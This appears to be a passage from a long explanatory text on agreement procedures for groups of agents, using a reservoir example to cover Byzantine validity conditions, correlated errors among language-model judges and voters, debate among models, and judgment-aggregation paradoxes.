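For single numbers, convex validity, also called honest-range validity, requires the decision to lie between the lowest and highest honest inputs. It suits measurements because the decision doesn't have to match anyone's reading exactly. On a network where messages arrive on time, it needs n > 3f, or n > 2f with signatures, according to *General Convex Agreement with Near-Optimal Communication* (Dufay, Ghinea and Paramonov, 2026).

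Agreeing on several quantities together can require more agents. For d quantities, guaranteeing that the decision is a weighted average of honest reports requires n > (d + 1)f, even with signatures. If the reservoir agents had to agree on level, inflow and demand, they would need nine agents to withstand two liars. They could avoid needing the extra agents by settling each quantity separately, but the three results together might describe a situation that no weighted average of honest reports would produce.

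The condition also makes sense only if values between two honest answers are reasonable. Suppose agents are diagnosing a low reading and write 1 for drought, 2 for a leak and 3 for a broken gauge. If some honest agents answer 1 and others answer 3, a decision of 2 satisfies the condition because it is within their range, even though no honest agent suspects a leak.

The honest readings for the reservoir run from 39.70 m to 40.10 m. Decisions of 39.75 m and 40.05 m are both valid, but only the first leads to a cut.

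### Staying near the honest median

Stolz and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Byzantine Agreement with Median Validity*, require the decision to be close to the median of the honest agents' inputs. How close it must be depends on f, the number of liars the procedure must withstand among n agents. If f is zero, the decision must be the true median. If f is the largest number that n ≥ 3f + 1 allows, the decision need only fall within the range of the honest inputs. Their procedure takes f + 1 phases.

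*SENATE* (2018), a protocol for wireless networks, measures closeness by counting places in the sorted list of honest readings. The decision may be up to f places from the honest median. With five honest readings and f = 2, it may fall anywhere from the lowest honest reading to the highest.

*A Fair and Resilient Decentralized Clock Network for Transaction Ordering* (Constantinescu, Ghinea and colleagues, 2023) establishes how close to the honest median a group with n > 3f can be guaranteed to get. The best achievable distance is f/2 places, rounded up, when messages arrive on time, and f places when they may not. If messages arrive on time, the reservoir agents can therefore stay within one place of the honest median of 39.90 m by taking the median of all seven reports. The result will be from 39.80 m to 39.95 m, so they are certain to cut.

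If messages can be late, the agents may have to act on only five reports. Suppose A's and B's reports are missing. The median of the other five is E's 40.10 m, so the agents miss the trigger even though four of the five honest agents read a level below 40.0 m.

The table shows what the best achievable version of each condition guarantees for the original readings:

| Condition | Messages on time | No limit on delays |
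|---|---|---|
| Strong validity | either verdict | either verdict |
| Differential validity | cut | either verdict |
| Honest range | either verdict | either verdict |
| Median validity | cut | either verdict |

### Passing a check

External validity requires the decision to pass a test that every agent can run, even if no honest agent proposed it. Civit and colleagues explain that blockchains, which are shared transaction records without a central keeper, use this condition because their honest members rarely propose identical blocks. When their proposals differ, strong validity would allow a liar's block to win even if it contained a transaction with a forged signature. Checking every signature prevents this.

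The reservoir agents could require any verdict to come with at least five signed readings from the correct day and a correctly calculated median. This would catch bad arithmetic, forged reports and last month's figures. It would miss F's 40.60 m, which F really did sign, because external validity guarantees only that a verdict passes the check.

The condition also assumes that all honest agents get the same, correct answer from the check. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) considers what happens if the check is an AI model's judgment. In its example, several AI agents review a request to give a software account more access. They all receive the same evidence, follow the voting rules and sign their votes, but they still approve a change that breaks a security rule.

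### Voting on the trigger or agreeing on the level

The reservoir agents can vote on whether the level is below 40.0 m, or they can agree on a level and then compare it with 40.0 m. The original readings give a 4 to 3 vote for "below", which falls short of a quorum of five, but their median is 39.95 m, which leads to a cut.

The quorum causes this difference, not the order of the steps. The median of seven readings is below 40.0 m exactly when at least four of the readings are, so a simple majority vote would also have led to a cut.

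Requiring a fifth vote ensures that at least three of the five honest agents support the verdict, because at most two of the five votes can be lies. More generally, any quorum larger than (n + f)/2 includes a majority of the honest agents, so a quorum verdict never overrules that majority, although the agents may not reach a verdict.

The median can overrule most of the honest agents, as it does in the earlier case where D reads 40.05 m and the agents don't cut. The median of the honest readings is 39.90 m, and three of the five honest agents read a level below the threshold. F and G have decided the outcome without preventing agreement or pushing the result outside the range of honest readings. A vote would have been 4 to 3 for "not below", again with no verdict. If the agents kept pumping after that vote, the reservoir would be no better off, but they would know that the question was open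 and could measure again.

The agents could instead use a yes-or-no agreement procedure that always finishes. But its only guarantee about the verdict would be strong validity, which allows either verdict when the honest agents disagree.

The agents lose nothing by exchanging readings first, because they can still count votes from the list of readings. Civit and colleagues prove that agents can meet any achievable condition by agreeing on a list of n − f inputs and applying a suitable rule to it. A list of votes does not show whether E's reading was 10 cm or 10 m above the threshold.

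Agreeing on numbers first can give a worse result when the dispute is about which of two events happened first. Suppose Alice's payment and Bookie's cancellation cross, and five agents record when each message reached them, in minutes after noon:

| Message | Four honest agents | One liar | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Cancellation | 2, 2, 5, 5 | 2 | 2 |

The medians put the cancellation first, although every honest agent received the payment first. Both medians are within the honest range, so the error comes from comparing them. If the agents had voted on the order instead, they would have put the payment first by 4 to 1. Since all the honest agents agree on the order, a protocol with strong validity would also have guaranteed the right answer. It therefore helps to frame the question so that honest agents are likely to give the same answer.

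### How far from the threshold is safe

Honest agents are sure to agree about a water level only if the true level is more than ε from the threshold T, where ε is the largest error of a working sensor. Every honest reading then falls on the correct side of T, so the five honest agents form a quorum by themselves and the median is on the correct side too. With T = 40.0 m and ε = 0.3 m, a threshold verdict is guaranteed to be correct if the level is below 39.7 m or above 40.3 m. The true level of 39.9 m is between these limits, so the agents have no such guarantee.

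The agents don't know the true level, but the median lies between two honest readings, so it is also within ε of the true level. A median below 39.7 m therefore proves that the level is below 40.0 m. The agents are certain to get such a median only if the true level is below T − 2ε, or 39.4 m. If the true level is between 39.4 m and 39.7 m, they will reach the right verdict but may be unable to prove it.

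Inside the unsafe band, the risk depends on how close the level is to the threshold. Suppose each honest sensor's error is independent and equally likely to be anything up to 0.3 m in either direction, and F and G always report a high level. If all seven reports arrive, the chances are:

| True level (m) | Median: no cut | Quorum of five: cut | Quorum of five: no verdict | Quorum of five: "not below" |
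|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.9 | 54% | 13% | 66% | 21% |
| 39.8 | 20% | 40% | 56% | 4% |
| 39.6 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If F and G were honest, the median would miss the trigger only 17% of the time at 39.9 m and 2% at 39.8 m. At 39.9 m, the quorum produces fewer wrong verdicts than the median but leaves about two-thirds of cases undecided.

The agents can move the unsafe band if one kind of error is worse than the other. If they cut whenever the median is below T + ε, or 40.3 m, they will never miss a true shortage, but they may cut unnecessarily when the level is between 40.0 m and 40.6 m.

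More accurate sensors narrow the band, and halving ε halves its width. Adding honest agents with equally accurate sensors makes a wrong verdict less likely if their errors are independent, but it doesn't narrow the band, because all the sensors could still err in the same direction.

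## When honest agents make the same mistake

The quorum rules described so far limit the harm that f Byzantine agents can do, but not how many honest agents can be wrong at once. Adding agents makes a wrong verdict very unlikely if honest agents' errors are independent, but may barely reduce the risk if the agents share a source of error.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for asking several agents instead of one is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The chance that a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is right approaches certainty as the group grows, provided that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

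If each of n agents is wrong with probability r, and n is odd, the chance of a wrong majority is the sum of C(n, k) rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n. For seven agents that are each wrong 10% of the time, this is

35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027

If seven agents make errors independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong about 0.27% of the time. With 21 such agents, the majority is wrong about once in 740,000 votes. The effect reverses if the agents are usually wrong. When seven agents are each wrong 60% of the time, their majority is wrong 71% of the time, and a larger group is wrong even more often.

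### A cause that misleads everyone

Suppose again that all seven reservoir sensors stand at the end of the lake where wind piles up water. On 5% of days the wind makes them all read too high. On other days each sensor is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0027 = 5.3% of days. Adding sensors at the same end brings the error rate closer to 5% but never below it.

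He and Yu prove more generally that if a hidden cause makes a quorum of agents endorse the same false claim, a false verdict is at least as likely as that cause.

A shared influence can also be a matter of degree, as when some questions are harder than others for every model. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) represents this by giving each model a hidden score on every question. Part of the score is common to all the models, and a model answers wrongly when its score is low enough. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, the paper's formula gives a minimum error of 3.5%, no matter how many models vote or how someone combines the votes.

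In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that Condorcet's theorem requires the fact itself to be the latest common cause of the jurors' votes. But jurors rely on a shared body of evidence about the crime. If that evidence is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict it suggests. Language-model agents that all read the same search results are in the same position.

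The theorem still doesn't apply if we consider only the windy days. The sensors' remaining errors may well be independent on those days, but each sensor is more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that the theorem's two assumptions are generally in tension in this way.

### How many independent agents a group is worth

The correlation between two agents' errors, ρ, is 0 if one agent's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if they are always wrong on the same cases. If every pair among n agents has the same correlation, the group's effective size is

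n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A group's effective size is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as the group's does. It follows from the formula for averaging correlated gauges. As the number of agents n grows, the effective size approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, so a group with a correlation of 0.5 never has an effective size above two.

Researchers have measured this for panels of "judges", language models that grade answers or label data. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, instead gave teams of small models questions on mathematics,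 science and general knowledge. Some of the teams were copies of one model.

| Source | Group | Error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 copies of one model | 0.64 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 5 models from different developers | 0.54 | 1.6 |

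All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test.

Effective size is a useful warning, but two groups with the same effective size can differ in how often their majority votes are wrong. For example, suppose that in one group of seven agents, exactly three, chosen at random each time, are wrong in 23.3% of cases, and nobody is wrong in the rest. In another group of seven, a common cause misleads every agent in 2.8% of cases, and in the rest each agent is independently wrong 7.4% of the time. In both groups, each agent is wrong 10% of the time, every pair has a correlation of 0.26, and the effective size is 2.7. But the first group's majority is never wrong, while the second's is wrong in 2.9% of cases. He and Yu therefore recommend measuring how often many agents fail together, as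 well as how often pairs do.

### Shared errors across language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind, covering more than 350 models. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

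Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. These models are now old, but in September 2026 Hossain and colleagues found that errors were also more strongly related among the accurate frontier judges they tested, including judges from different providers.

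Matching wrong answers matter most when a question has many possible answers, because wrong answers that differ are unlikely to form a majority. A yes-or-no trigger, such as whether the level is below 40.0 m, has only one possible wrong answer, so any two agents that are wrong about it will agree. The only protection is for agents to be wrong on different occasions.

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In an October 2026 test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

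Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or better sources rather than consensus. But the average model scored only about 75%, so someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best may still do better with the vote than with a model picked at random. Another reason the vote fell short of the best model is that the weakest models, which scored below 60%, counted as much as the strongest. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document that none of the models had been given or a court ruling issued after their training, and no voting rule can make up for that.

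Voting can work well when errors are less correlated. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote 12 candidate answers to each problem and a panel of different models chose among them. On every benchmark that left room for improvement, the panel chose better than any other method tested. The paper's formula, which uses the measured correlation between the models' errors, predicted the panel's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points on average.

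### When an honest quorum is wrong

Agents that follow every voting rule can still certify something false, as in the software account example. He and Yu call this the Honest Quorum Problem. They add two quantities to n, f and the quorum q. The first, e, is the largest number of honest agents expected to endorse the same false claim. The second, u, is the largest number of honest votes expected to be missing when a claim is true, because agents reject it, abstain or run out of time. Three conditions follow.

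For correctness, the quorum q must be greater than f + e. A false claim can collect at most f votes from Byzantine agents and e from mistaken honest ones, so it cannot reach a quorum of that size.

Agreement requires 2q − n > f, which is the earlier rule that any two quorums must share an honest agent. Honest mistakes don't change this requirement, because a mistaken agent still votes only one way.

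The f Byzantine agents may refuse to vote and u honest votes may be missing, so q can be at most n − f − u if the agents are to make progress.

With seven agents and f = 2, agreement again requires a quorum of at least 5. Progress requires q ≤ 5 − u, so q must be exactly 5 and no honest vote may be lost (u = 0). Correctness then requires 5 > 2 + e, so at most two honest agents may share an error.

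In a yes-or-no vote, each mistaken honest agent both adds a vote to the false verdict and removes one from the true verdict:

| Honest agents that share the error | Most votes for the false verdict | Honest votes for the true verdict | What F and G can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | nothing |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | prevent a verdict |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | prevent a verdict |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | secure the false verdict |

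The original readings put the reservoir agents in the second row, because only E is wrong. If wind had also pushed C's and D's readings above 40.0 m, then C, D and E, together with F and G, would have certified "not below" with five valid signatures, outvoting A and B, who were right.

A larger group can lose more honest votes and still make progress. Progress requires n > 3f + 2u, so each additional lost honest vote requires two more agents. With f = 2, nine agents can tolerate one lost honest vote and eleven can tolerate two. Adding agents helps only if they don't make the same errors as the existing ones, since otherwise e and u grow along with n.

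He and Yu illustrate the difference with invented figures for two groups of seven, each with f = 1. In a group of identical agents, they assume five may share an error and two votes may be lost. Correctness then requires a quorum of 7, but progress allows at most 4, so no quorum size works. In a mixed group, they assume two may share an error and one vote may be lost, and a quorum of 5 meets all three conditions.

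The value of e also depends on how much risk the designers accept, because it is a limit that holds only with a stated probability. In the windy lake example with five honest agents, more than two of them are wrong together on about 5.8% of days. Designers who accept a 6% risk can set e at 2 and use a quorum of 5. If they accept only a 1% risk, they must allow for all five being wrong, and the quorum would have to be greater than 7.

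### Why counting votes cannot certify truth

Requiring unanimity doesn't solve the problem either. He and Yu prove that no rule based only on who voted and how they voted can guarantee a true verdict unless something limits how the agents' errors combine.

Suppose seven signed votes for "below" arrive. The level might be 39.9 m with every sensor working, or 40.1 m with a faulty software update making every sensor read 20 cm too low. The votes are identical in both cases, so a rule that accepts them in the first case must also accept them in the second. More signatures would not help, because they would also be identical in both cases.

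A guarantee therefore needs something besides the votes. He and Yu list a mechanical test of whether the claim is true, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, and a justified limit on how many honest agents will endorse a falsehood. The reservoir agents might use a camera pointed at a painted depth scale at the other end of the lake. A software fault in the sensors would not affect the camera.

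### Three models and 1,189 questions

The experiment most relevant to shared triggers asked language models whether real events had happened. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) used 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. The questions came from markets that had closed since May 2025, and Kalshi's own rulings served as the correct answers. An oracle here is a procedure that reports a fact about the world so that an automated contract can pay out.

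GPT-5 Nano (labeled GPT-4o in the paper's tables), DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B acted as the oracle. For each question, all three received the same search results, up to ten in total. Each model answered yes or no and gave a confidence level.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 82.42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 81.24% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
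| Majority vote after debate | 76.11% |

If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. The measured correlations between pairs of models were 0.529, 0.580 and 0.689, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Weighted voting was only one percentage point more accurate than the best single model, and its lead over the simple majority came from so few questions that it could be due to chance.

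The three models agreed on 978 questions, and 114 of those unanimous answers were wrong. With independent errors, there would have been about seven.

Some of these failures came from the shared search results. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the start of 2026. It did, but the ten sources supplied were all forecasts published in 2023 and 2024. All three models answered no because they saw no report of the rise and took that as evidence that it had not happened. A fourth model reading the same sources might well have done the same.

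In other cases the models had the evidence but misread it in the same way. One question was whether a US budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered no because no source explicitly said that the bill had become law.

Agreement was still informative. Unanimous answers were right 88.34% of the time, compared with 57.82% for two-to-one votes. Stated confidence helped to sort the unanimous answers further:

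| | Average confidence above the median | Average confidence below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 97.87% correct (563 questions) | 75.42% correct (415 questions) |
| Two to one | 56.52% correct (46 questions) | 58.18% correct (165 questions) |

Kota proposes automatically settling only the unanimous, confident cases and sending the rest to a human judge. The unanimous, confident cases made up 47% of the total, and 12 of their 563 answers were still wrong. The error rate may be somewhat higher on new questions, because the 0.91 confidence threshold came from the same data.

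The method would probably need adjusting for each subject. Weighted voting was right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 58.0% of questions about companies. A group that tested its agents on match results could badly overestimate how well they would judge a disputed business event.

### When discussion spreads mistakes

Letting agents explain their answers to each other can spread errors instead of correcting them. In Kota's debate test, each model answered, read the other two models' anonymized reasoning, and answered again. The final majority was right on only 76.11% of questions, which is worse than any of the models scored alone in the first test. Kota attributes this to "persuasive error propagation", in which a correct model changes its answer after reading the reasoning of a confident but mistaken one.

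The paper's counts suggest that this explains only a small part of the drop. The models changed their answers 88 times out of 3,567, going from right to wrong 45 times and from wrong to right 43 times, a net loss of two correct answers. Before reading each other's reasoning, they had agreed on a wrong answer to 198 questions, compared with 114 in the test without debate. Most of the gap therefore existed before the debate began, so something else must have caused it.

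The changes do show some harm to GPT-5 Nano, the model whose errors overlapped least with the others'. It abandoned 26 right answers and corrected only 16 wrong ones. This is worrying because an agent that makes different mistakes is the most valuable member of a group, and it loses that value if it gives way to the majority.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, provide clearer evidence that debate can make judgements worse. They had small models judge whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. In debates, three agents criticised each other's verdicts for up to five rounds. Every debate they tested scored below its strongest member judging alone. The smallest loss was about 0.7 percentage points, and the best debate between different models lost 3.3. Voting without debate made little difference. The ten juries of three scored between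 88.82% and 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

Discussion can also appear more useful than it is. Fortuna and Bertalanič let small models revise their answers to school mathematics problems after seeing their teammates' responses. Accuracy in teams of five rose from 34.1% to 61.9%, but the gain was almost the same with one teammate as with 29. The models had to give their first answer before explaining it, so the improvement probably came largely from a chance to think, which an agent could have had without teammates.

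The reservoir agents can limit the harm by signing and sending their votes before they read anyone else's reasons. If later discussion changes an agent's mind, the others can see both votes and ask what new evidence justified the change.

### Reducing shared error

The most direct remedy is for agents to use different evidence. Sensors at both ends of the lake would not all read high in the same wind, and agents that searched different sources might have found a report of the S&P 500's actual level. Having many agents read the same source mostly guards against careless reading.

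Using different models helps avoid shared mistakes more than changing the settings of one model. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so changing the prompt helped less than changing the family. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that making one model's output more random did not improve its votes, because the extra variety was mostly different wrong answers.

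The benefit of mixing models depends on the question. Fortuna and Bertalanič also asked for rough numerical estimates. On these, a team of five small models from different developers beat its best member because some of their errors cancelled out. When a similar team voted on questions with one right answer, it scored 2.5 percentage points below its best member. A group may therefore gain more from mixing models if it agrees on a number before applying a threshold than if it votes.

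Choosing the most accurate agents can be a mistake if they all fail on the same cases. Turkmen and colleagues built panels by repeatedly adding the model that gave the panel the most new information. On medical questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews, these panels consistently did better than panels of the most accurate individual models.

Comparing agents' arguments can recover a correct answer that only a minority of them hold. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the step where agents' reasoning diverges and has a separate model compare the arguments at that step, instead of counting who holds each view. Using small models, this scored about 3.2 percentage points higher than majority voting on average. Where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it chose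 the right answer 65% of the time on school mathematics and 82% on competition problems. It has nothing to compare if all the agents make the same mistake, and a bare sensor reading contains no reasoning to examine. The equivalent check for a sensor is a second instrument that works in a different way.

None of these measures guarantees independence. He and Yu cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs, and they count diversity as useful only if it lowers the measured values of e or u. To measure e and u, designers run the whole group on cases with known answers and record how many agents fail on each. The tests should include traps, such as a false document that every agent will read, because an opponent who knows the group's shared weaknesses can choose cases that exploit them. Hossain and colleagues recommend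 using trusted examples to choose the voting method, since the best one depends on whether most agents share the errors or only a few do.

Rare shared failures take a lot of testing to rule out. If a group gets through 300 representative cases without one, its designers can be 95% confident only that such failures happen less than about 1% of the time. The result also goes out of date, so He and Yu suggest repeating the tests every 30 days, and immediately if anyone updates a model or changes its tools or sources.

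## Rules with several conditions and inconsistent majorities

So far the reservoir agents have had only one condition to settle. Suppose they change the rule so that the cut is due only if the level is low and the inflow forecast for the coming month is also low. They then vote as follows:

| Agents | Level low? | Forecast low? | Cut due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | yes |
| D, E | yes | no | no |
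| F, G | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 5 to 2 | yes, 5 to 2 | no, 4 to 3 |

Every agent has applied the rule correctly to its own beliefs. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the cut that follows from them, because five agents accept each condition and only three accept both. This can happen even when every agent is honest. An agreement procedure doesn't help, because it would give every agent the same contradictory verdicts.

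### From the courtroom to the discursive dilemma

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) retells an example from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and conduct that broke it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins 2 to 1. If they vote on each issue and then apply the law, the defendant loses. This conflict is called the doctrinal paradox.

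List and Pettit describe a broader problem, the discursive dilemma, which affects any group that takes positions on connected questions. A group that follows its majority on every question may contradict itself, so it must sometimes overrule a majority to stay consistent. Mongin (2012) also treats the paradox and the dilemma as separate problems.

More conditions can sharpen the conflict. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers will give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so each condition passes 2 to 1 even though all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

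### Why no simple voting rule avoids it

Majority voting is not the only method with this flaw. List and Pettit proved that every procedure with three plausible features shares it, provided that the agenda contains at least two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim. The features are:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of ballots, as long as each agent's own ballot is rational.
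- Anonymity: the result does not depend on which agent cast which ballot.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A ballot or group verdict is rational if it accepts each proposition or its negation (completeness), never accepts both (consistency), and accepts whatever follows from the propositions it accepts (deductive closure). By the theorem, no procedure with the three features always produces a rational group verdict.

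The proof starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together imply that two propositions with equal support must get the same verdict. Suppose three of the seven agents accept both conditions, one accepts only that the level is low, one accepts only that the forecast is low, and two accept neither. Then "the level is low", "the forecast is low" and "they are not both low" have four supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "both are low" without accepting "the level is low", which follows from it.

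A similar arrangement works for any larger odd number of agents. With an even number, a tie is enough, because a proposition and its negation then have equal support.

### Restricting the votes or the voters

Any solution has to give up at least one of these requirements, and universal domain can be given up if the agents' opinions follow a certain pattern. List showed that majority voting is consistent if an odd number of agents can be arranged in a line so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. The group then adopts the opinions of the agent in the middle.

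The reservoir agents can't form such a line because three groups would each have to stand at an end, and a line has only two. A, B and C alone accept the cut, D and E alone reject the forecast, and F and G alone reject the level. If F and G also rejected the forecast, the agents could line up in order from A to G, and the group would adopt D's view that the level is low, the forecast is not, and no cut is due.

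Discussion may align opinions in this way, but it is not guaranteed to. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, observed that people usually talk until they agree, while software agents could not yet do so. Language-model agents now can, although talking may also spread mistakes among them.

Giving up anonymity means letting one agent decide, at least when the majorities conflict. That agent's ballot is consistent, so the verdict is too. But seven owners who don't trust one another are unlikely to accept this, and the chosen agent might be F.

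### Four procedures for the same votes

The premise-based procedure does not satisfy systematicity. The agents take majority votes only on the conditions and work out the conclusion from the results. Both conditions pass 5 to 2, so the cut is due, although four of the seven agents think it is not.

Endriss, Grandi and Porello point out in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2012) that this procedure can overrule even a unanimous group. Suppose a different rule required a cut if the level, the forecast or the snowpack were low. If three agents thought only the level was low, two only the forecast and two only the snowpack, all seven would believe a cut was due, but no condition would get a majority, so the procedure would order no cut.

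The agents must also agree on what counts as a premise. If "the forecast is low" meant that either of two weather services predicted little rain, the agents could vote on the forecast as a whole or on each service separately, and the results might differ.

Under the conclusion-based procedure, the agents vote only on whether the cut is due, and they decide by 4 to 3 that it is not. This procedure gives up completeness, because the group takes no position on the conditions. The group would also have difficulty explaining its decision, since D and E vote no because of the forecast, F and G vote no because of the level, and a 5 to 2 majority rejects each reason.

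A distance-based procedure considers every consistent verdict and chooses the one that disagrees with the fewest individual votes. It resembles a method that Kemeny proposed for combining rankings in 1959. For the reservoir there are four consistent verdicts:

| Possible verdict | Votes against it on level | On forecast | On cut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low, cut | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Only level low, no cut | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
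| Only forecast low, no cut | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Neither low, no cut | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |

The agents should therefore cut, because overruling the narrow vote on the cut contradicts fewer votes than overruling either of the wider votes on the conditions. For the three judges, three of the four possible verdicts each contradict four votes, so the court would need a tie-breaking rule.

The result also depends on how the agents divide up the questions. If they listed each agent's duty to cut as a separate proposition, there would be seven conclusions instead of one. Ordering the cut would then contradict 2 + 2 + 7 × 4 = 32 votes. Rejecting one of the conditions would contradict only 2 + 5 + 7 × 3 = 28, so the same opinions would lead to no cut.

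A supermajority procedure accepts a proposition only if enough agents support it. List and Pettit report that the result is always consistent if acceptance requires more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, where k is the number of propositions, not counting negations separately. With three propositions and seven agents, acceptance requires at least five votes. The propositions "the level is low", "the forecast is low" and "they are not both low" can't all be true, so each agent with a consistent ballot rejects at least one, which makes at least seven rejections. If all three had at least five votes, there would be at most six rejections, so the procedure can't accept all three.

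Both conditions pass with exactly five votes, but neither "the cut is due" nor its negation passes. The agents can leave the question undecided, or they can infer from the two accepted conditions that the cut is due. Inferring it gives up systematicity, as the premise-based procedure does.

The guarantee also requires every ballot to be consistent, but Byzantine agents can cast inconsistent ones. Suppose one honest agent accepts both conditions, two accept only the level and two accept only the forecast. If two Byzantine agents accept both conditions but also vote that the level and forecast are not both low, all three propositions reach five votes. Software can prevent this by rejecting contradictory ballots.

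The procedures give these results for the original votes:

| Procedure | Level low? | Forecast low? | Cut due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes |
| Conclusion-based | no position | no position | no |
| Distance-based | yes | yes | yes |
| Supermajority of five | yes | yes | undecided |
| Supermajority of five, with inference | yes | yes | yes |

### Which procedure finds the truth more often

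If the aim is to find out whether a cut is really due, one can compare the procedures by how often they are right. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) compares the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures in this way by extending Condorcet's jury theorem to two conditions. In its model, each condition is true with probability q, each agent judges each condition correctly with probability p, and all of these events are independent.

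Take seven agents with p = 0.7. The chance that the majority is right about one condition is

M = 35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³ + 21 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3² + 7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 + 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.874

Suppose both conditions are true, so a cut is due. The premise-based procedure reaches the right verdict only if the majority is right about both, which has a probability of 0.874² = 76.4%. In the conclusion-based procedure, each agent votes for the cut only if it is right about both conditions, which has a probability of 0.7² = 49%. A majority of the seven therefore votes for the cut only 47.8% of the time, and adding more such agents would lower that percentage.

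Now suppose that only one condition is true. An agent wrongly votes for the cut only if it is right about the true condition and wrong about the false one, a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%. The other 79% of the time it votes correctly, even if it has misjudged both conditions. The same method gives the chance of a correct verdict in each case:

| Conditions that are true | Correct verdict | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
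|---|---|---|---|
| Both | cut | 76.4% | 47.8% |
| One | no cut | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| Neither | no cut | 98.4% | 99.8% |

The better procedure overall therefore depends on how often the conditions are true. If each is true half the time, the premise-based procedure is right 88.2% of the time and the conclusion-based one 84.9%. If each is true only 20% of the time, the premise-based procedure is right 94.5% of the time and the conclusion-based one 96.5%. With p = 0.7, the premise-based procedure is more accurate when q is above about 0.37.

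In *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of their paper, Bovens and Rabinowicz explain that conclusion-based voting is more likely to reach the right conclusion by mistake. It therefore does relatively well when voters are few and not very competent, and the conditions are seldom true. Premise-based voting is better in most other cases.

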